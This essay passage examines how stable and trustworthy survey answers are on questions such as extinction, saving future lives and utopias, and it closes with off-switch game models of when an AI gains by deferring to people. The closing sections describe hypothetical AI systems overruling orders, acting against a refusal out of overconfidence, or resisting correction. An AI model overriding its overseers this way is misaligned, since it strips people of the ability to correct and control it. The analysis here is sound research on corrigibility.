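One objection to Ghafouri and colleagues' wider argument is that people were just not paying attention. They reply that the inconsistencies persisted among people who passed attention checks. That's only a partial answer, because someone can pass a check and stop paying attention ten minutes later. In one of their own cases, a reply that only repeated the user's words received a score of 91.

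Another objection is that better statistical models could absorb the noise. The researchers who propose repeating questions accept that such models exist, but argue that someone with no view needs different treatment from someone whose view was measured badly. They estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a $5,000 rating job would add $250. They concede that nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent raters would produce a better AI.

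*One small planned retest repeated the same items, so no one had to decide which items were similar.* In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own past conversations. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs in total again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. They stuck with their choice in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had called one answer much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it only slightly better.

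With so few judgments, the gap between strong and slight preferences could be due to chance, but the kidney studies suggest the same pattern. A move to "about the same" also counted as a failure, so some of the changes were small. Still, these people reversed or dropped almost a third of their preferences within three days, even though they were judging answers to their own questions and so had more reason to care than Wu's participants.

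### How far a steady answer can be trusted

People in these studies changed their answers more often when the options were close, and questions about unprecedented futures are likely to be close for many people, much like a kidney case with four details on each side. People also rarely think about such futures, and Converse found the least stable answers on issues remote from daily life. An AI should therefore expect lower retest scores than in the kidney studies, at least until people have thought about the subject for some time.

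Low reliability limits validity. If errors in the answers are random and independent, the correlation between the answers and people's real values cannot exceed the square root of the retest correlation. With a retest correlation of 0.4, the limit is about 0.63. Asking several times and averaging the answers raises the limit, but it reduces only the errors that differ from one occasion to the next.

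High reliability doesn't guarantee validity, as the steady but arbitrary prices in the scream experiment showed. People may also remember what they said and repeat it to seem consistent.

The kidney studies suggest that people can also score high on stability by ignoring most of the question. Someone who always gives the kidney to the patient with more children will give the same answer on a retest whenever the patients differ in how many children they have. That rule may be their considered view or just a quick way to get through sixty comparisons, and a retest alone cannot show which.

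Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that developers could give less weight to inconsistent raters. In the kidney studies, this would have given more influence to people who considered fewer details. On questions about copied minds, it could favor people who find the question easy over those who see why it is hard. Retests are safer for sorting questions than for weighting raters. When nearly everyone repeats their answer, as in the easy kidney cases, asking once may be enough. Boerstler and colleagues say the same about choices where researchers have good reason to expect a clear preference. When many people switch, an AI that acts on a single round of answers may do something the same people would have voted against a week later.

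## Surveys about extinction, distant generations and utopias

People in the kidney studies knew roughly what it means to wait for an organ. Researchers have also asked people about human extinction, lives a century from now and ideal societies. These questions are much closer to what an AI would ask before acting on a long-range plan. Wording matters a great deal in these surveys, because a few added sentences can change which consequences people think about.

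### How much worse extinction is than near-extinction

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, because only extinction would end humanity's future. He expected most people to disagree with him.

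Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested Parfit's prediction. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that immediately kills 100%. The researchers used 80% rather than Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then judged whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% and 100% dead. The researchers counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction uniquely bad.

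Parfit was right that most people do not find extinction uniquely bad. In the British sample, 50 of the 213 people who answered this question (23%) found it uniquely bad.

Other participants read altered versions. In one, the catastrophe killed zebras instead of people. In another, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. A version with a reminder kept the original outcomes but asked participants to consider the long-term consequences. They read that humanity could recover from losing many people and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died. In the utopian version, participants read that humanity, if it survived, would live for a very long time in a future "better than today in every conceivable way", with no war, crime or depression.

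| Version | Britain (1,251 people) | United States (855 people) | Oxford students (196 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

The percentages are the shares of respondents who found extinction uniquely bad. The rise in the sterility version could be due to chance in the American sample, but the other rises were too large for that.

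People who did not find extinction uniquely bad still thought it was bad. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78% called it bad, and the average answer to how strongly they felt it needed to be prevented was 6.01 out of 7. The question about differences asks for something narrower. Let L be how much worse it is to lose 80% of people than to have no catastrophe, and D be how much worse again it is to lose everyone. Then:

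badness of extinction / badness of near-extinction = (L + D) / L

This ratio is above 2 if D is larger than L and below 2 if D is smaller. So respondents are in effect judging whether extinction is more or less than twice as bad as losing 80% of people.

Suppose an AI could cut either the risk of extinction by one percentage point or the risk of the 80% catastrophe by two. If it followed the majority of British respondents, it would cut the risk of the 80% catastrophe when they were asked the original question and the risk of extinction when they were asked the utopian one. When they were given the reminder, they were almost evenly split.

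Even a clear majority would give the AI little guidance when the numbers are less balanced. Schubert and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's estimate that humanity's future could hold at least 10^16 lives. If every one of those lives counted equally, extinction would be about 1.6 million times as bad as a catastrophe that killed 80% of today's population, or about 6.4 billion people. Someone who thinks extinction is that much worse would give the same answer to the survey as someone who thinks it is 2.1 times as bad.

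### Whether the reminder was a frame or a lesson

People could have worked out everything in the reminder for themselves, since everyone knows that an extinct species has no future. The outcomes were worded exactly as in the original version. The rise from 23% to 50% therefore looks like a framing effect by the usual definition.

People could also be learning. Schubert and colleagues think that people often fail to consider the long-term consequences of extinction, and that more of them might find it uniquely bad if they thought harder. There is some evidence for this in both the British and the American samples, where people who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test measures whether someone resists the first answer that comes to mind. But high scorers may differ from other people in many ways, including what they have read.

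The reminder was also one-sided, because it brought up the long future but added nothing about the billions of people who would die or what the survivors would go through. A reminder about them might have moved the answers the other way. If people had learned something, they should keep their new answer on rereading the original question a month later, and after hearing the best case for the other side. Each participant in these experiments answered only one version, so the results can't show whether the change would last.

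The utopian version is different because it changes the outcomes. In the survey of 183 Americans, people on average expected the future to be about as good as the present, and those who expected a better future judged extinction to be worse (a correlation of 0.51). A person could therefore call extinction uniquely bad when picturing a wonderful future but not an ordinary one, without changing their values. The further rise from 50% to 77% is some evidence that people's answers respond sensibly to what the future would be like.

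This is of limited help to an AI because nobody knows whether the future will be a utopia. If the AI describes a utopia in its question, it supplies the forecast that decides the answer. If it describes no future, people rely on their own forecasts, which the AI doesn't learn. It would have to ask people what they expect as well as what they value, and check whether differences in their expectations explain differences in their verdicts.

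In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, a blog post about the research, Schubert concluded that people's views on extinction "may be relatively unstable". He suggested that small changes of wording may have especially large effects on questions about extinction and the long-term future, because these questions are hard and most people haven't thought much about them. The figures support this only weakly, because the short reminder changed views on extinction about as much as rewording changes views on other moral questions. The reminder's effect was about 0.66 in Britain and 0.57 in the United States, on a scale where the average framing effect on moral judgments was 0.50. The utopian version's effect was about 1.3 in Britain, similar to that of the disease problem, but this version changed the facts as well as the words.

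The wording made little difference to people who already had a view. Schubert and colleagues surveyed 71 people whose most important cause was reducing existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Of those who answered the question about differences, 24 of 28 found extinction uniquely bad in the original version, as did 35 of 37 in the utopian version, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking about the subject for years may make a person's answer stable. But the researchers recruited these people for their commitment to this cause, so the result can't show that more thought would lead others to the same conclusion.

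The percentages also exclude some participants, because only those who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst were asked the question about differences. This removed 17% of the British participants who read the original version and 22% of those who read the reminder. Among Oxford students, it removed 34 of the 99 who read the original version and 15 of the 97 who read the utopian one. Some of these people may have been careless, but others may believe that the planet would be better off without humans, or that a quick end for everyone is better than life after a catastrophe. An AI that filtered its respondents this way would miss these views. Counting everyone in the British sample lowers the shares from 23%, 50% and 77% to 19%, 39% and 67% but doesn't change the pattern.

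### Lives saved now or in fifty years

Economists have asked about saving smaller numbers of lives in future generations. For *Discounting Human Lives*, Cropper, Aydede and Portney (1991) telephoned about 1,600 households in and around Washington and in Maryland. In a typical question, pollution would kill 100 people this year and 200 people fifty years from now. The government could afford only one of two equally expensive programs, one that would save 100 lives now and another that would save 200 lives in fifty years.

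The researchers used the choices to work out a discount rate, the percentage by which a life counts for less with each year that passes before it is saved. If someone discounts at a constant rate r, compounded continuously, then:

value of a life saved in T years / value of a life saved now = e^(−rT)

In the example, a person is indifferent between the programs if their annual discount rate r is about 1.4%, the rate at which 200 × e^(−50r) = 100. Anyone who discounts faster should choose Program A. Cropper and colleagues varied the numbers and the delay to estimate the average rate across the sample. The right-hand column below is calculated from their averages.

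| Delay | Average discount rate | Lives saved later that equal one life saved now |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 8% | about 7 |
| 50 years | 6% | about 20 |
| 100 years | 3% | about 20 |

These rates may overstate how much less people care about future lives than about present ones. The researchers asked people who chose the present program every time to explain why. In the Maryland survey, 47% of them said that future lives would be saved some other way. In the Washington survey, 30% said that better technology would make it possible to save future lives as well as current ones. Others mentioned uncertainty about the future. These people may value a life in fifty years as highly as a life today but doubt that Program B would be needed or would work. A discount rate calculated from their choices combines their forecasts with their values, as a yes or no to a long-range plan does.

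Excluding the people who expected someone else to solve the problem lowered the average rate only a little, from about 8% to 6.5% over 25 years and from about 3% to 2.7% over 100 years. But the researchers asked the follow-up question only of people who always chose the present, and they warned that short telephone interviews may not get people to think carefully about such difficult questions.

Some answers hardly depended on the number of lives saved. In Washington, about 44% of people preferred the present program whether the alternative would save 1,000 lives in fifty years or 15,000, much as the payments for birds barely rose with the number of birds. In Maryland, about 10% of people chose the future program even when it would save no more lives than the present one.

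Cropper and colleagues published a longer study in 1994. According to *Discounting Beyond Death*, an article in a student research journal, it was a 12-to-15-minute telephone survey about delays of 5 to 100 years, and it also found that the discount rate fell as the delay grew. The article adds that later studies did not always find the same.

The most direct challenge came from the psychologist Shane Frederick, who suspected that the way the question was asked produced the discounting. In 2003 he divided 401 people among several versions of a survey about saving lives now or in the future. According to *How to measure time preferences* (Hardisty, Thompson and colleagues, 2013), he compared seven ways of asking, including choosing between programs, rating them, and matching, in which people name the number of future lives that would be just as good to save as a given number of present ones.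 The results varied widely. In many formats people showed no preference for the present generation, and matching produced less discounting than choosing.

The difference could reverse a policy. Suppose one program would save 100 lives now and another would save 1,000 lives in fifty years. At a discount rate of 6%, the 1,000 future lives count for about 50 present ones, so the first program is worth about twice as much as the second. With no discounting, the second is worth ten times as much as the first. An AI that learned people's preferences from choices like those in the telephone survey would save the 100 and let the 1,000 die. An AI that used one of the formats that showed no discounting would do the opposite, and it too could claim to be following public opinion.

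Frederick thought asking people to choose between different numbers of present and future lives hints that they ought to discount the future ones, since "otherwise, why would the experimenter be asking the question". Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic had warned about this kind of hint decades earlier. Frederick also thought different formats bring some considerations to mind and suppress others, such as uncertainty about whether the future lives would really be saved. If he is right, people answered sensibly in every format, but only the telephone question encouraged them to think about that uncertainty.

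Preferences about sequences of outcomes also depend on how people are asked. Earlier studies had usually found that people prefer a series that improves over time. In Frederick and Loewenstein's *Conflicting motives in evaluations of sequences* (2008), this preference disappeared when people priced the series or divided a total between periods. *Valuing Sequences of Lives Lost or Saved Over Time* (Guyse, Keller and Huynh, 2020) distinguishes sequences from comparisons between the present and one future date, and places the evidence that people discount future lives in the second category.

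Deciding which method to trust is hard. Hardisty and colleagues compared several methods using money instead of lives. In one study of 516 people, half imagined that their city could pay every citizen a $300 rebate now or a different amount in one, ten or fifty years, and the other half weighed present losses against future ones. Across two studies, matching gave people fewer hints about the expected answer and fitted a standard mathematical model better, but choice questions better predicted whether people smoked or paid off their credit cards.

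Hardisty and colleagues mention the view that no method is best because people construct their preferences when asked, whatever the method. They reply that a researcher who wants to predict behavior can prefer the method that predicts it. This works for credit card use, but how people handle their own debts is weak evidence of what they think they owe people in 2126. Donations and votes on climate policy would be more relevant, but they also depend on forecasts.

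### Why written utopias repel people

Nearly everybody wants to avoid extinction and pollution deaths, but an AI working toward a long-range plan would also need to know what people want instead. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes collecting descriptions of ideal societies from existing writing, adding some of his own, and polling several hundred people online about them. No description averaged 4 or higher on a five-point scale.

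The most popular description emphasized freedom. It included the line "If you aren't interfering with someone else's life, you can do whatever you want". It also said that technology and wealth let everyone afford whatever they want, and that everyone feels happy and has strong friendships. Karnofsky had not expected it to win, because most of the people he polled were on the political left. His description centered on government did very badly.

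People rated single features much higher than descriptions of whole societies. Karnofsky reports in *Visualizing Utopia* that "no one goes hungry", "there is no violent conflict" and "there is no discrimination by race or gender" each averaged 4.5 or higher. He thinks complete descriptions fail for three reasons. They sound dull because they leave out conflict and challenge, which give people much of their satisfaction and many of their friendships. They sound uniform because it is hard to describe many people living in very different ways, and any particular way of life appeals to only a few. They sound alien because people value countless details of their current lives that no description can include. A vague description can avoid the last two problems, but it is hard to picture.

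Karnofsky concludes that utopias are hard to describe, but that this doesn't make a wonderful future impossible. He adds that a description of today's world would have horrified most people a thousand years ago, even though today's world is probably much better than theirs on the whole.

This evidence is informal. It comes from blog posts about an online poll whose respondents leaned heavily to one side of politics, and Karnofsky himself jokes that polling people about utopias is goofy. Most respondents could also mildly like a society whose average rating is below 4 out of 5. The comparison between single features and whole societies isn't controlled either. The description of a whole society may score lower because it includes features that many people dislike, such as the communal child-rearing in B. F. Skinner's novel *Walden Two*, rather than because it is longer or more detailed. A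 proper test would describe the same society to different groups in more or less detail.

If vagueness does raise scores, it creates a problem for an AI seeking approval for a plan. Each person can imagine their own favorite life in a world where "everyone can live as they choose", so two people can approve it while picturing incompatible worlds. One might picture a world where anyone can copy their mind, and the other a world where nobody has to compete with copies. Their approval would be sincere, but it wouldn't show that they wanted the same thing.

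In *Eutopia is Scary*, Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further than Karnofsky and argues that a good future should shock us. He imagines bringing Benjamin Franklin to the early twenty-first century. Franklin might well agree that life had improved, but Yudkowsky thinks he would also be amazed, disgusted and frightened. Yudkowsky thinks a better future would disturb us in the same way, and that writers of utopias go wrong by trying to make them comforting.

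He tried to write a story set in such a world by adding every arguably good idea that offended him. One was that people would keep science out of public conversation, as we avoid revealing the end of a film, so that others could have the pleasure of discovery. He liked the result more than his serious proposals and began to wonder whether some of the offensive ideas were right.

The experiment, whose only participant was the author, shows how quickly someone can grow attached to a world they imagined. Yudkowsky calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying fallacy and says that very few of the possible changes that would disturb us are improvements.

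His argument does weaken people's first reactions as evidence. Suppose that one in ten of the radical futures an AI could describe would be good, and that 80% of the good ones and 95% of the bad ones would shock people. If people are shocked, the chance that the future is good falls only from 10% to about 9%. If they aren't, it rises to about 31%. These numbers are invented, but they show that an AI could learn little from people's horror if good and bad futures were almost equally likely to horrify them. The AI still wouldn't have a reason to go ahead, because the chance that the future was good would remain low.

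### Whether distance changes how people judge

Psychologists have proposed a more general reason to distrust answers about the distant future. According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about things that are further away in time or space, less likely, or less connected to themselves. For example, someone thinks about celebrating love a year before a friend's wedding, and about what to wear and how to get there the day before. If this also happened with distant futures, people might judge a world of copied minds by broad values such as freedom while it was a century away, and by practical details such as rent and inheritance as it came closer. Their preferences would then shift in a predictable direction. Schubert had wondered whether such distance changes people's frame of mind about the long-term future.

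The theory's best-known test, published by Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope in 1998, included only 32 people. Participants imagined doing everyday activities either tomorrow or next year, and picked the better of two descriptions for each. For locking a door, they could choose the concrete "putting a key in the lock" or the more abstract "securing the house". Those who imagined next year chose the abstract descriptions more often, and the effect was large (d = 0.92).

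Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues published a much larger test, *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, in 2026. Laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people, each in one of four experiments.

| Kind of distance | Effect in the original study | Effect in the large test |
|---|---|---|
| Time (tomorrow or next year) | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space (near or far from home) | 0.55 | 0.04 |
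| Social (someone similar or different) | none comparable | −0.27 |
| Likelihood (95% or 5% chance) | none comparable | 0.03 |

Only the effect of time was both in the predicted direction and distinguishable from zero, and it was barely distinguishable. With an effect of 0.92, a randomly chosen person thinking about next year would choose abstract descriptions more often than a randomly chosen person thinking about tomorrow about 74% of the time, compared with about 52% for an effect of 0.08. The negative social effect disappeared when the researchers accounted for some of the abstract descriptions also being more pleasant.

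The result has limits. Calderon and colleagues tried five computer-based measures of abstract thinking and only one worked, so all four experiments depended on it. They did not test whether distance changes people's later decisions, which is the part of the theory that matters most for surveys. Their participants were about 22 on average, and the longest delay was a year.

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary in the same journal, attributes the failure to inattentive participants, poor translations and weak or confusing instructions. It also presents a new analysis of part of the data and a new experiment, both of which show an effect of time. But other evidence also suggests a small effect or none. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a summary presented at the conference of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, describes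 replications of 20 randomly chosen studies with samples 2.5 times the original size. Nineteen failed, and the average correlation was below 0.10. Calderon and colleagues also describe a reanalysis by Maier and others, which put the average effect of psychological distance on abstract thinking near zero after correcting for the tendency to publish positive results.

The case for instability therefore loses one of its mechanisms. Researchers no longer have good reason to expect people's judgments of a future to change simply because it is distant, or to apply a standard correction for the number of years. They also lose a reason to hope that distance would help people judge by their deepest values, free from everyday concerns. The effects of the extinction reminder and of the different ways of asking about future lives still stand, because researchers observed them directly and they don't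 depend on the theory.

### Plans that take decades

Respondents in these surveys judged outcomes that arrive in a single step. Schubert and colleagues described catastrophes that had already happened, Cropper and colleagues described programs certain to save a fixed number of lives, and Karnofsky described finished societies. A forty-year plan has stages, each of which can fail, and people would have to make sacrifices years before seeing any benefit. An AI can therefore learn little from these surveys about how firmly people would stand by such a plan.

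The discounting results suggest one way a plan could lose support. In the telephone surveys, people valued a life saved in either 50 or 100 years at around a twentieth of a life saved now. Suppose they must choose today between saving 100 lives in 50 years and saving 120 lives in 100 years. The 100 lives count for about 5 present lives and the 120 for about 6, so they choose the later program. Fifty years on, the choice is between saving 100 people immediately and saving 120 in another 50 years. If people still discount in the same way, the 120 lives count for about 6, against 100, and they abandon the plan even though nothing has gone wrong with it.

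An AI could respond by asking for approval one step at a time. Karnofsky thinks real societies improve this way. He argues that someone from 300 years ago who lived through every change since then might accept the modern world, even though seeing it suddenly would horrify them. Gradual change also lets different people try different things, then stop if they want to.

But people can approve each step without approving the end result, as Tversky and Kahneman's pair of money decisions showed. The earlier steps will also have shaped the people who approve the later ones. A society might allow a single backup copy for dying patients, then copies for the healthy, then copies that can inherit, and end up in a world its citizens would have refused at the start.

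A better survey about copied minds, superintelligence or radical life extension would describe the whole path as well as the next step, and would ask about people's expectations and values separately. It would give half the sample a reminder in favor of the plan and the other half a reminder against it, then question everyone again some weeks later without the reminders. If the two groups still disagreed, the reminders would have had a lasting effect on people's opinions, and an AI that used one of them would have to justify its choice.

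## How much an AI gains by deferring to unreliable answers

An answer that changes with the wording of the question may still be a better guide than the AI's own guess. Whether the AI should follow it depends on how often such answers are right, how confident the AI already is, and how bad a mistake would be. A simple model from AI safety research gives a way to calculate this trade-off.

### The off-switch game

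In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a robot would have reason to let a person switch it off. Their robot is considering an action worth some amount U to the person, and U may be negative. The person knows U but can't write it down for the robot, which has only a probability for each possible value. The robot is designed to do whatever is best for the person. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. The robot could stand for any AI and the off switch for any refusal, so the model also fits an AI that asks before starting a forty-year plan.

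Let π(U) be the chance that the person approves an action worth U, and let E[ ] stand for an average over the values the AI thinks possible, weighted by their probabilities. Then:

worth of acting = E[U]

worth of doing nothing = 0

worth of asking and obeying = E[π(U) · U]

If the person approves every good action and refuses every bad one, deferring to them keeps all the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with a value of 0. Deferring is therefore worth at least as much as acting without asking or doing nothing, and it is worth more than either if the AI thinks the action could be good or bad. When the AI is very confident, the gain is small but still positive.

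If the person is guessing, their approval has nothing to do with U. If they approve a fraction c of the time, obeying is worth c × E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so it can't beat the better of acting and doing nothing. An AI that knew the person's answers were pure non-attitudes would learn nothing by asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

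### How accurate the judge has to be

Most people asked about an unprecedented future will be somewhere between a faultless judge and a toddler. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 otherwise, so that acting is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the judge is right 70% of the time, whether the action is good or bad, then obeying is worth:

0.8 × 0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 5

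With a judge who is right 90% of the time, it is worth:

0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 10 = 7

The AI loses by obeying the less accurate judge and gains by obeying the more accurate one. More generally, let p be the AI's confidence that the action is good, q the judge's accuracy, and k the size of the gain or loss:

worth of acting = k(2p − 1)

worth of obeying = k[pq − (1 − p)(1 − q)] = k(p + q − 1)

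Obeying is better than acting when q is greater than p. If the AI thinks the action is probably bad, it would otherwise do nothing, and obeying is better when q is greater than 1 − p. In both cases the judge's accuracy must exceed the AI's prior confidence in its own best guess, so an AI that is certain never gains by obeying someone who makes mistakes. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a similar result for a human of limited rationality: the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

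Retests set an upper limit on q. If errors are independent, then by the formula used earlier for voters, people who repeat only 68% of their answers are right at most 80% of the time, and possibly much less often.

The rule changes when the stakes are unequal. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, extended the calculation to any beliefs and any pattern of human error. They found that the AI needs only five numbers to decide whether to defer: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the human judge's accuracy in each case. Deferring is better than acting when the judge's refusals prevent more harm than the benefit they lose.

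The table compares the first example with the earlier plan, which is worth 10 if it succeeds and −100 if it is botched, with a 5% chance of a botch. The last two judges are invented to show how framing could change a judge's answers. One has read a rosy description and approves almost everything, and the other has read a gloomy description and often refuses.

| Who decides | Good actions approved | Bad actions approved | Worth, +10 or −10 (80% chance of good) | Worth, +10 or −100 (95% chance of good) |
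|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI, which acts | 100% | 100% | 6.0 | 4.5 |
| Faultless judge | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| Judge right 90% of the time | 90% | 10% | 7.0 | 8.1 |
| Judge right 70% of the time | 70% | 30% | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Judge after a rosy description | 95% | 90% | 5.8 | 4.5 |
| Judge after a gloomy description | 60% | 10% | 4.6 | 5.2 |

In the last column, an AI that is 95% confident still does better by obeying a judge who is right only 70% of the time. Any accuracy above about 66% is enough, because preventing one disaster outweighs mistakenly refusing many good plans. The rosy framing gives better results when a failure would lose as much as a success would gain, and the gloomy framing does when failure would be a catastrophe.

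### Using an answer without obeying it

An AI could also treat an answer as evidence and then decide for itself. In the first example, a yes from the 70% judge raises the chance that the action is good from 80% to about 90%, and a no lowers it to about 63%. The AI acts either way, so its expected payoff is 6, the same as without asking. A no from the 90% judge lowers the chance to about 31%, so the AI doesn't act. Asking that judge raises the expected payoff to 7.

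Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, credits the general result to I. J. Good, who proved in 1967 that a coherent agent always prefers to collect free evidence before deciding. Frank Ramsey and Janina Hosiasson had anticipated him. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a short proof. The evidence lets the agent pick the best action for each possible answer instead of one action for all cases, and the average of those best results is never lower than the average result of the best single action.

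*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) applies the idea to a series of orders. If a robot's model of a person is right, inferring what the person wants from their orders and acting on that does at least as well on average as obeying every order. As the robot learns more, it follows only the orders it considers best for the person. But an AI that overrules people whenever it disagrees strongly enough is not deferring to them, even if it learns from their orders.

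The theorem also has conditions that constructed preferences may not meet. Schwarz notes that it assumes getting the answer does not itself change how good any action is, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) makes a related point about situations where actions change the probabilities they depend on. Asking people about copied minds could break this kind of assumption. Someone who had never thought about copying may come to dread it because the AI asked, and a plan to allow copying would then be worse for them. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem does not carry over to agents with imprecise beliefs or desires. An AI would be such an agent if it could only place a plan's chance of success somewhere between 10% and 60%, as it would with many long-range plans.

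### What more questions can fix

If a judge isn't accurate enough, the AI can ask more questions, but this helps only with some kinds of error. Saris (2009), in *The MTMM approach to coping with measurement errors in survey research*, describes a standard model of survey answers. Simplified, it is:

answer = value + method effect + random error

Random error changes every time someone asks, while the method effect stays the same for as long as the method does. Suppose that method effects vary from one method to another with a variance of 4, and that random errors also have a variance of 4. The average of a person's answers then misses their value by an expected squared error of:

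method variance / number of methods + error variance / number of questions

| Questions | Methods | Left from method effects | Left from random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 100 | 1 | 4 | 0.04 | 4.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 | 1.04 |

Four questions asked in four different ways are more useful than a hundred asked in one way. Polling thousands of people with one method doesn't help either if the method biases all their answers in the same direction.

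Cernat and Oberski, in *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model*, measured these parts in a British survey. People answered six questions about immigration at the start of an interview and again at the end, in two of eight possible versions. The versions differed in whether the statement favored immigration, whether "agree" came first, and whether the scale had 2 points or 11. The variance in people's underlying views was between 4.1 and 9.4, depending on the question. The three features added 0.30, 0.42 and 0.87 to the variance, and random error was the largest source of unreliability. Some checks on the error estimates failed. For example, the estimated tendency to agree with any statement was not related to a separate measure of that tendency.

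Method effects were therefore modest on a subject that British people have argued about for decades. They would probably be larger for questions about copied minds, because people would have less settled views and be more easily swayed by the wording.

Averaging over methods works only if the method effects are independent and centered on the person's value. Saris assumes that they are uncorrelated, reasoning that people react differently to different methods, but some researchers allow for correlations. If the effects of any two methods had a correlation of 0.5, four methods would leave a variance of 2.5 from method effects instead of 1, and even an unlimited number would leave 2. The effects could easily be correlated if every question about copying reminded the person of the same film.

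If the effects aren't centered on the value, the average will settle on the wrong figure. Opinions, like the values in the oil-spill surveys, can't be checked against a right answer. Saris points out that when two methods disagree about an opinion, at least one is biased, and both may be.

Averaging answers across methods produces a number even if there is no value behind the answers, as some accounts of preference hold. Oberski, in *A tutorial on estimating ‘true-score’ multitrait-multimethod models with lavaan in R*, explains that survey theory uses "true score" to mean the answer a question can be expected to get. Even someone with no view has a true score in this sense, so if there is no underlying value, the average measures only the typical reaction to whichever methods the researcher chose. An AI that averaged the British answers to the original extinction question, the reminder and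 the utopian version would report that 50% of people find extinction uniquely bad. Without the utopian version, it would report about 37%. People could reasonably disagree about whether to include that version, since it describes a future that may never happen.

### Plans have to be judged twice

The off-switch game assumes that the judge knows what the action is worth. This is plausible for a cup of coffee, but approving a forty-year plan also takes a forecast. If someone forecasts correctly 70% of the time and judges outcomes correctly 90% of the time, the chance that they get both right is:

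0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63

On a yes-or-no question, two mistakes can cancel out, which adds at most 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 to this person's accuracy. Even at 66%, obeying them would be worth 4.6 in the first example, compared with 6 for acting. If they had only needed to judge the outcome, obeying them would have been worth 7.

Forecasts get harder as plans get longer. Someone who is right about each of five stages 90% of the time, independently, is right about all five only 59% of the time. The AI could forecast the outcome itself and ask people only what they think of it, but this would replace their forecasting errors with its own and let it write the description that people react to. It would also ignore what people know about the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that even a robot with a perfect grasp of someone's wishes might not know a fact that makes its action disastrous.

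### When the AI is wrong about itself

These calculations assume that the AI's confidence is accurate. Suppose it is 80% sure about actions that turn out well only 60% of the time. Acting is then worth 2 and obeying the 70% judge is worth 3, but the AI calculates 6 for acting and 5 for obeying, so it acts. Overconfidence can do far more damage when a failure would be catastrophic. If the plan with a −100 outcome has a 20% chance of failing instead of 5%, acting is worth −12 and obeying the 70% judge is worth −0.4.

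Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the results in favor of deference assume a correct prior and a correct model of what people might value. Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model left out things that the person cared about. It obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that obeyed every order. Extra, irrelevant features in the model did much less harm. Similarly, an AI that understood the wish to survive but not the wish to leave the family home to one's own children would treat refusals to allow copying as mistakes.

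A model of human error can also be wrong. In the version of the off-switch game with an imperfect judge, people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake. This fits the kidney studies, where people changed their answers most when the options were close, but it fits the extinction surveys poorly, because a short reminder changed many answers about the worst outcome on the list. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that inferring people's values from their behavior is highly sensitive to wrong assumptions about how they choose, and that no realistic model will be free of such errors.

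Milli and colleagues recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. They also propose that a robot obey its first few orders while checking how many fit its model. If too few do, it keeps obeying. However, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot that is too uncertain is of little use, and that this loss of usefulness grows with the number of options it has.

### Reasons to defer that don't depend on accuracy

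An AI can have reasons to defer besides gaining information. The off-switch result applies to an AI that is already trying to serve people, and *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that building one is a difficult open problem. It proposes a way of changing any goal so that an AI pursuing it will accept updates, without having to treat an instruction to stop as evidence about what people value. This matters most when the AI's goals are wrong, since it may then have no interest in that evidence.

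People may also have a right to decide, however accurate their answers are. An AI may be fairly sure that someone would like a plan and still have no permission to carry it out. Election officials don't test voters' judgment before counting their votes, and a competent adult can refuse an operation that a surgeon is 95% sure would help. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats preferences as a sign of what a person tends to value, and makes learning them part of a wider theory of AI systems that act under a mandate.

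If the AI needs permission and not just information, it should respond differently to a weak answer. An AI that uses the answer only as information will go ahead after a no from the 70% judge, because it still estimates that the action is probably good, while an AI that needs permission will stop. In the first example, this loses an average of 1 point out of 6, and many people would gladly accept that loss to keep the decision in their own hands.

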